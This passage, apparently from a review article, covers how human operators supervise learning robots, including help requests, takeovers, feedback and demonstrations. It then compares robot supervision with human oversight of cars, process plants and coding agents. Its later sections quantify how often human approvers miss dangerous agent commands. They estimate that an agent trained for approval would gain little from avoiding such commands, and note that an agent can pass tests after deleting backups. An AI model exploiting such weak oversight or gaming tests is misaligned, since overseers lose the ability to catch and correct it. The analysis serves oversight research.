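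A robot can also ask for help when its progress stalls. In the method of Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, it asks when its performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps, and then has to wait before asking again. On a simulated cube-picking task, this robot succeeded every time and used 13.2% of its help budget, compared with 26.6% for a robot that always asked. A robot that asked at random also succeeded every time and used 12.6%. The researchers say the task was so simple that help was useful almost anywhere. The result therefore supports asking less often, but it doesn't show that asking when progress stalls is better than asking at random.

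One recommendation is for the robot to wait one to two typical attempts without improvement before asking for help. That suits a robot whose learning has stalled, but it is too slow for one whose module has just jammed.

### Help requests with real people

In a user study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people did a concentration task while supervising three simulated robots that inserted pegs. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots performed 80% better and the people did 58% better on their own task than with the next best method. The people also switched tasks less often and reported less frustration.

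Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, ran a larger study on a real robot. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. Each person did three 10-minute sessions in random order. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sounded an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned system decided when to alert them. It was trained on data from the earlier tunnel study, with a reward that favoured requests that led to progress.

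| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts clearly helped the team explore more ground with less effort. The difference in recovery time could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that people responded faster or gave better help.

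The higher share of successful alerts partly reflects how the researchers counted them. An alert succeeded if the robot made progress after the person's help and before the next alert. With 17 alerts in 10 minutes, the average gap is about 35 seconds, and with 10.7 learned alerts it is about 56 seconds. Learned alerts therefore had more time, on average, to count as successes.

A simulated test gives better evidence that the help itself made a difference. Jiang and colleagues picked 40 moments, ran each one with and without help from a simulated person, and found that the robot covered 7.7 m² more with help. The simulated person always responded immediately, unlike real operators.

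The robot's navigation software stayed the same throughout the study, so the results are about teamwork and not about learning from the help.

### When the robot doesn't ask

An operator who relies on a robot's help requests may never see the errors that don't trigger one. Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simulated maze in *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*. They stopped the robot's training early, so that on average 91.8% of its chosen actions led to the goal in reasonable time. The robot asked for help in the 15% of states where it was least confident in its choice.

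Their best measure of confidence compared the critic's current estimate for an action with the upper end of its recent estimates. A large gap meant that the estimate hadn't settled. With this measure, the robot asked for help with 82.7% of its wrong actions and left the person alone for 90.9% of its right ones. In 1,000 states, that works out as follows:

| | Robot asks | Robot doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
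| Wrong action (82) | 68 | 14 |
| Right action (918) | 84 | 834 |

Wrong actions were rare, so more than half of the help requests were unnecessary even though the measure was fairly accurate. That share will grow as the policy improves unless the threshold also changes.

If the operator watches the robot and catches 60% of the errors it misses, about 6 of the 82 wrong actions go uncaught. If they do other work and catch only 10%, about 13 go uncaught. But the robot saves the operator time only if they don't spend that time watching it.

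Even after a robot requests help, the operator needs time to look up and work out what is happening. Drivers holding a handheld device were similarly slower to take over. Crockett and colleagues avoided this problem by having the robot stop and wait for an answer. A moving car can't do this, but a robot arm usually can if it asks before anything falls.

They also had seven people supervise the maze robot in two-minute rounds while playing a card-matching game. The robot found 24.0 targets on average when it asked for help and 19.3 when people decided for themselves when to take over. All seven said that deciding for themselves took more mental effort, but the difference in NASA-TLX scores was not statistically significant. The analysis appears to overstate the independence of the 14 rounds, which came from only seven people, so its p-values are probably too small. Two-minute rounds are also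 too short to show how waiting an hour for a help request affects someone.

Help requests also change what the learning algorithm can infer from a takeover. If the robot's requests prompt every takeover, the timing reflects the robot's confidence, not the operator's judgement. With the figures above, penalising the step before each takeover would penalise a sound action more than half the time. AGSA, the method of Xue and colleagues, deals with this by asking the operator whether each request was justified. The absence of a takeover is also weaker evidence of approval, because the operator may have been looking at something else.

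### Feedback after each attempt

Help requests affect when people step in, but not how well they steer. Operators often don't know that a successful attempt was a poor training example, so Narayanan and colleagues built a system that tells them. It uses a language model to turn measures of jerkiness, stalling and progress into written advice. When handovers failed, for instance, the advice was to hold the object at its very edge to leave room for the other hand.

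On 100 recorded attempts, the system caught 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It mostly missed failures in which something blocked the camera's view or the loss of progress was slight. The advice arrived 43 seconds after the attempt, or 20 seconds if the analysis started while the operator was still working. A human expert needed 15 seconds, so the system's main advantage is that no expert has to be there.

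Three novices then tried it in a small pilot study. In the handover task, only one of them received feedback.

| Average over 30 attempts | Operator 1, no feedback | Operator 2, no feedback | Operator 3, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 45.4 s | 71.8 s | 51.0 s |
| Quality score out of 10 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Major errors | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Success rate | 67% | 53% | 87% |

Operator 3 did best on everything except speed. But on every measure except success rate, the two operators without feedback differ from each other more than Operator 1 differs from Operator 3, so Operator 3 may simply have been better at the task. Operator 1 did better with feedback, but on a different task, which could also explain the improvement.

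An attempt counted as successful if it had no more than three errors. The system that scored the attempts also wrote the advice, so operators could learn to raise their scores without producing better data for the robot. Narayanan and colleagues didn't test this by training a policy on the demonstrations, which they list as future work.

The system would also need changes before it could judge corrections. It treats repeated backtracking as a fault, but an operator who lifts a jammed module away from the slot must first move backwards. Its reference images come from expert demonstrations, which probably include few jams. Waiting for its advice also lengthens sessions. If each attempt lasts 50 seconds and the advice takes 20, a session of 30 attempts grows from 25 minutes to 35.

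### Equipment and breaks

Better equipment has the most direct evidence of improving people's movements. In the ALOHA 2 study, operators worked faster when hanging retractors rather than motors carried the weight of the control arms. Aldaco and colleagues say the retractors also pull the arms back towards the centre, which keeps operators from over-rotating their wrists. But the operators carried out the whole task themselves, so the study didn't test corrections, and the researchers didn't compare policies trained on movements from the two setups.

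Their advice on rest has less evidence behind it. They recommend that operators take a break of at least two minutes at least every 10 minutes, stop whenever they feel tired, and switch tasks between breaks. But they report no comparison of operators who took breaks with operators who didn't. The advice is sensible for sore hands, but they didn't study whether two minutes is also enough to reverse the vigilance decrement.

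The time lost to breaks is easier to estimate. A two-minute break after every 10 minutes of work takes up a sixth of the session. In systems like HIL-SERL, the learning program could keep training on recorded data during the break, so breaks might slow training less than that fraction suggests. But the robot would then behave differently after the break, and the operator would need a few attempts to get used to it.

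### Asking for partial demonstrations

A team can also ask the operator to do less. The last few centimetres of a movement are often the hardest, so the operator could demonstrate everything before that and leave the ending to the robot.

Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, used a digital twin, a simulation that cameras keep in step with the real workspace, for a robot arm that has to reach a cube without hitting an obstacle. If the twin shows that the policy would fail after someone changes the workspace, an operator guides the virtual arm with a virtual-reality controller, and the policy retrains in simulation.

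One operator recorded ten complete demonstrations and ten partial ones that passed the obstacle but stopped 5 to 10 cm from the cube. The researchers rejected any attempt that touched the wall or the obstacle or missed its target. The table also shows how the robot performed after retraining with each set. Where it gives two figures, they come from two versions of the researchers' method.

| | No demonstrations | Complete | Partial |
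|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed for ten accepted | – | 230 | 77 |
| Recording time | – | 35 min | 10 min |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | – | 60.8 | 46.7 |
| Success after retraining | 100% | 100% | 83% and 100% |
| Training attempts with a collision, out of 3,000 | 422 | 124 and 134 | 246 and 319 |

The partial set took a third of the attempts and less than a third of the time. These figures come from one person in one session, and if that person recorded the partial set second, practice could explain some of the difference.

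In this workspace, the robot didn't need demonstrations to succeed. Demonstrations reduced collisions during training, and complete ones reduced them most. Collisions in simulation cause no damage, so the 10 minutes spent recording demonstrations had little benefit here, but demonstrations could matter for a robot that learns in the real world.

The benefit also depended on the algorithm and the obstacle. Sun and colleagues' method doesn't make the main policy copy the demonstrations, and two methods that do reached only 0% and 17% success with the partial set. When the researchers replaced the obstacle with a tall box and used partial demonstrations from a program, a copying method succeeded every time. Their own method succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 17% without demonstrations.

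Partial demonstrations also suited this task because its reward gives the arm points for every centimetre it moves closer to the cube. A demonstration that stops 5 to 10 cm short still earns roughly 80 to 90% of the points for a complete one. The memory-module task gives a reward only when the module is seated. A demonstration that stops above the slot therefore earns nothing, and the critic can learn its value only after the robot has finished the insertion from there.

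## What robot supervision shows about human oversight of learned systems

Companies and governments often rely on a person to catch the mistakes of a learned system, whether it drives a car, screens job applicants or writes software. Correcting a robot is a small version of that job. The operator watches a learned policy and has to notice when it fails, then correct it well and in time. The policy then trains on whatever the operator did. Researchers can measure each of these steps because they can show several people the same failure, score each correction against a reference policy and compare robots trained on different people's corrections.

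Four findings about robot supervision might apply to human oversight more generally. People step in late, a lack of intervention is weak evidence of approval, people seem to tolerate more as a system becomes reliable, and a system trained on their behaviour learns their mistakes. The robot experiments can't show whether this happens elsewhere, but evidence from process plants, a fatal car crash and the approval records of software agents allows a partial check.

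### Bainbridge's control rooms

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument against relying on a human monitor in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who only watch don't get the practice they need to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around it. After a long period of only watching, a skilled operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Takeovers also require more skill than usual because they happen when something unusual is going on.

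Fading skill probably doesn't explain the poor corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded, because their operators were steering regularly. It would lead to worse corrections from someone who supervises a robot that fails once a week. A robot trained by behavior cloning also learns from the operator's overshoot, which an industrial plant in 1983 did not.

Operators also need to know what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When a robot interrupts an operator's other work, the operator has a few seconds to do this.

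Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and she advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. A learned policy may hide faults in the same way. For example, an arm that has gripped a memory module crookedly can keep adjusting its path and look normal until the module hits the rim.

Her most serious objection concerns machines that decide better or faster than people. Nobody can check such decisions as they happen, so the monitor can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear what that judgement is worth if the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. This problem hardly arises with the memory module.

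*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on Bainbridge's argument, treats human variability as an asset that most of the usual remedies depend on. This view complicates the habit in robot learning of treating irregular takeovers as noise. An operator who steps in earlier than last time may have lost concentration or noticed something the recording leaves out.

### A supervised test car in Tempe

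On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path. At about the same time, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

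The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. A driver who needed 2.72 seconds, the average in the simulator studies of takeovers, would have been in time with 4 seconds but too late with 2. The comparison is rough because the simulator times mostly start with an alarm, whereas Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which saves time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

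The car's design left the operator very little time to intervene. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take control. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Bainbridge had argued 35 years earlier that failures lasting a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

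The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. Investigators ruled out fatigue. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, yet she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, citing research that links complacency to systems that rarely fail.

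One operator who watched television against company rules can't establish a general pattern, and the NTSB's explanation depends on wider research. The crash does show how little an employer may know about its overseers. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. Less than five months before the crash, the company had also cut from two people per car to one, according to Fortune (2019), while other companies such as GM's Cruise used two.

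The recordings also show that a period without a takeover can include time when the operator wasn't watching the road. On an earlier pass along the same stretch, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. If the car had been choosing ten actions a second and learning by a rule that treats the absence of a takeover as approval, it would have counted 265 actions that nobody had watched as approved.

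The grades in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* rely on people generally knowing in hindsight how late they intervened. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. She had far more at stake than someone grading a robot session, so her case doesn't discredit such grades, but it is a reason to check some of them against video.

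### Approving what a software agent does

A software agent is an AI system that uses tools, for instance to edit files or run commands on a computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each action, so its records cover more human oversight than any robot laboratory could observe. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

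If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session of coding tasks, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

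The fall resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison omits how often the testers and the check blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones. Users chose their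 mode, so other differences between the groups could explain part of that gap.

The testers added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the check caught. Using both raises the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the share would have reached about 90.5%. Commands that the check misses seem to be harder for people to catch too.

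People push back much more on plans, rejecting 39% of the approaches Claude Code proposes before starting work. This fits the finding that robot operators respond more to stalled progress than to any single bad action. In both cases, people seem better at judging a course of action than one step of it. But a user may reject a plan because they want something else, and the company doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse.

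### Trust and interruption

Trust seems to grow with use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of them, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. The experiments on delayed takeovers assumed a change in this direction.

The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that users don't simply stop paying attention as they come to trust the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the same increase as small.

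Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as the company acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, experienced supervisors waited longer than novices before intervening.

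Users interrupted the agent to supply missing context or corrections in about 32% of cases, and because it was slow or did too much in 17%. In another 19%, the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. A takeover penalty like RLIF's would punish sound actions in at least this last group. Claude itself classified the interruptions, so the shares are approximate.

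### What a system would learn from these overseers

None of this evidence directly tests whether a system inherits its overseer's errors. The plants that Bainbridge described didn't learn from their operators, and neither the crash report nor the approval figures cover training on what the overseer did. The best evidence still comes from the robot experiments. In the one by Zhao and colleagues, for example, a policy got worse at hanging a knot as poor corrections accumulated.

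The approval figures do allow an estimate of how weak the lesson would be. Suppose a developer trained an agent to win approval from people who accept 97% of safe commands and, like the paid testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. An agent that issued only safe commands would win approval 97% of the time. If one command in ten were dangerous, it would still win approval 95.9% of the time:

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.864 ≈ 0.959

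Avoiding every dangerous command would gain the agent about one percentage point. If the reviewers accepted 95% of dangerous commands, as testers did late in long sessions, the gain would be 0.2 points. Any small advantage of the dangerous commands, such as finishing sooner, could outweigh that. A separate test of the result would help, as the task reward does in robot learning, but only if it detects the harm, and a program can pass its tests even after the agent has deleted someone's backups.

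### What EU law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

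The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The duties probably don't apply to most coding agents and robots in training.

Its list matches the steps that robot researchers measure, but it sets no standard for how well the overseer must perform them. The Tempe operator had a steering wheel and a brake, three weeks of training and a clear view of the road, and still didn't act in time. Knowing about automation bias may help, but none of the evidence here shows that awareness alone keeps people attentive. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing operator inattention before they test on public roads.

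When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second person helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each missed 86.4% of errors, as the paid testers did, would still both miss about 75%.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In several ways, a robot operator has an easier job than someone overseeing a software agent. The operator can see a jammed module, but an agent can leave a wrong setting in a file that nobody opens for months. But even a visible error can go unnoticed if the supervisor isn't looking closely, as with the paid testers, who had the dangerous command on the screen in front of them.

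The robot tasks are also short. An attempt to seat the module might last half a minute. The median turn in Claude Code is similar, at about 45 seconds, but by early 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were less involved in complex tasks, where there is more to oversee. They had some involvement in 67% of agents' actions on those tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, perhaps because nobody wants to approve hundreds of steps.

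People can easily check whether the robot succeeded at the slot, and most failures require only a reset. Software is also fairly easy to check, because people can run it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. It estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which amounts to about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million actions.

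The most important difference is probably skill. A robot operator can usually recognise a bad action and do the task by hand, even if clumsily. RLIF's guarantee depends on the better of these two abilities. If an agent writes code that its user can't follow, the user has what Bainbridge called an impossible task. Both abilities may then be poor, which would make the guarantee very weak.

In other ways the robot operator has the harder job. A robot arm keeps moving while the operator decides, but a software agent that asks for approval can wait. Takeover delay then largely disappears, and the main risk is that the person approves commands without reading them. Rejecting a command takes one keypress, so awkward controls hardly matter. The computer can also log every command for a second person or a program to review later.

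Robot studies give a lower bound on how hard it is to oversee learned systems only if the robot operator's job is easier in every respect that matters. For recognising mistakes, this seems roughly true. The operators in these studies were often skilled, knew the task and could see the whole scene, yet they marked the same failure at different moments and sometimes overrode actions that were better than their own. People reviewing work they can't check are unlikely to do better. The size of the lower bound is unknown, because no robot study has measured what share of failures operators miss.

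The time a human has to react differs by setting. Someone supervising a car has a few seconds, a robot arm operator usually has somewhat more, and the reviewer of a paused agent can take as long as they like, so reaction delays measured in one setting are a poor guide to the others. Clumsy steering by the human is mostly a problem with robots.

The robot results are more likely to be a lower bound on the errors that learned systems inherit from human overseers, because in many of these experiments a separate signal of success could overrule the operator's mistakes. The takeover-only method that Mo and colleagues tested had no such signal and almost always failed.
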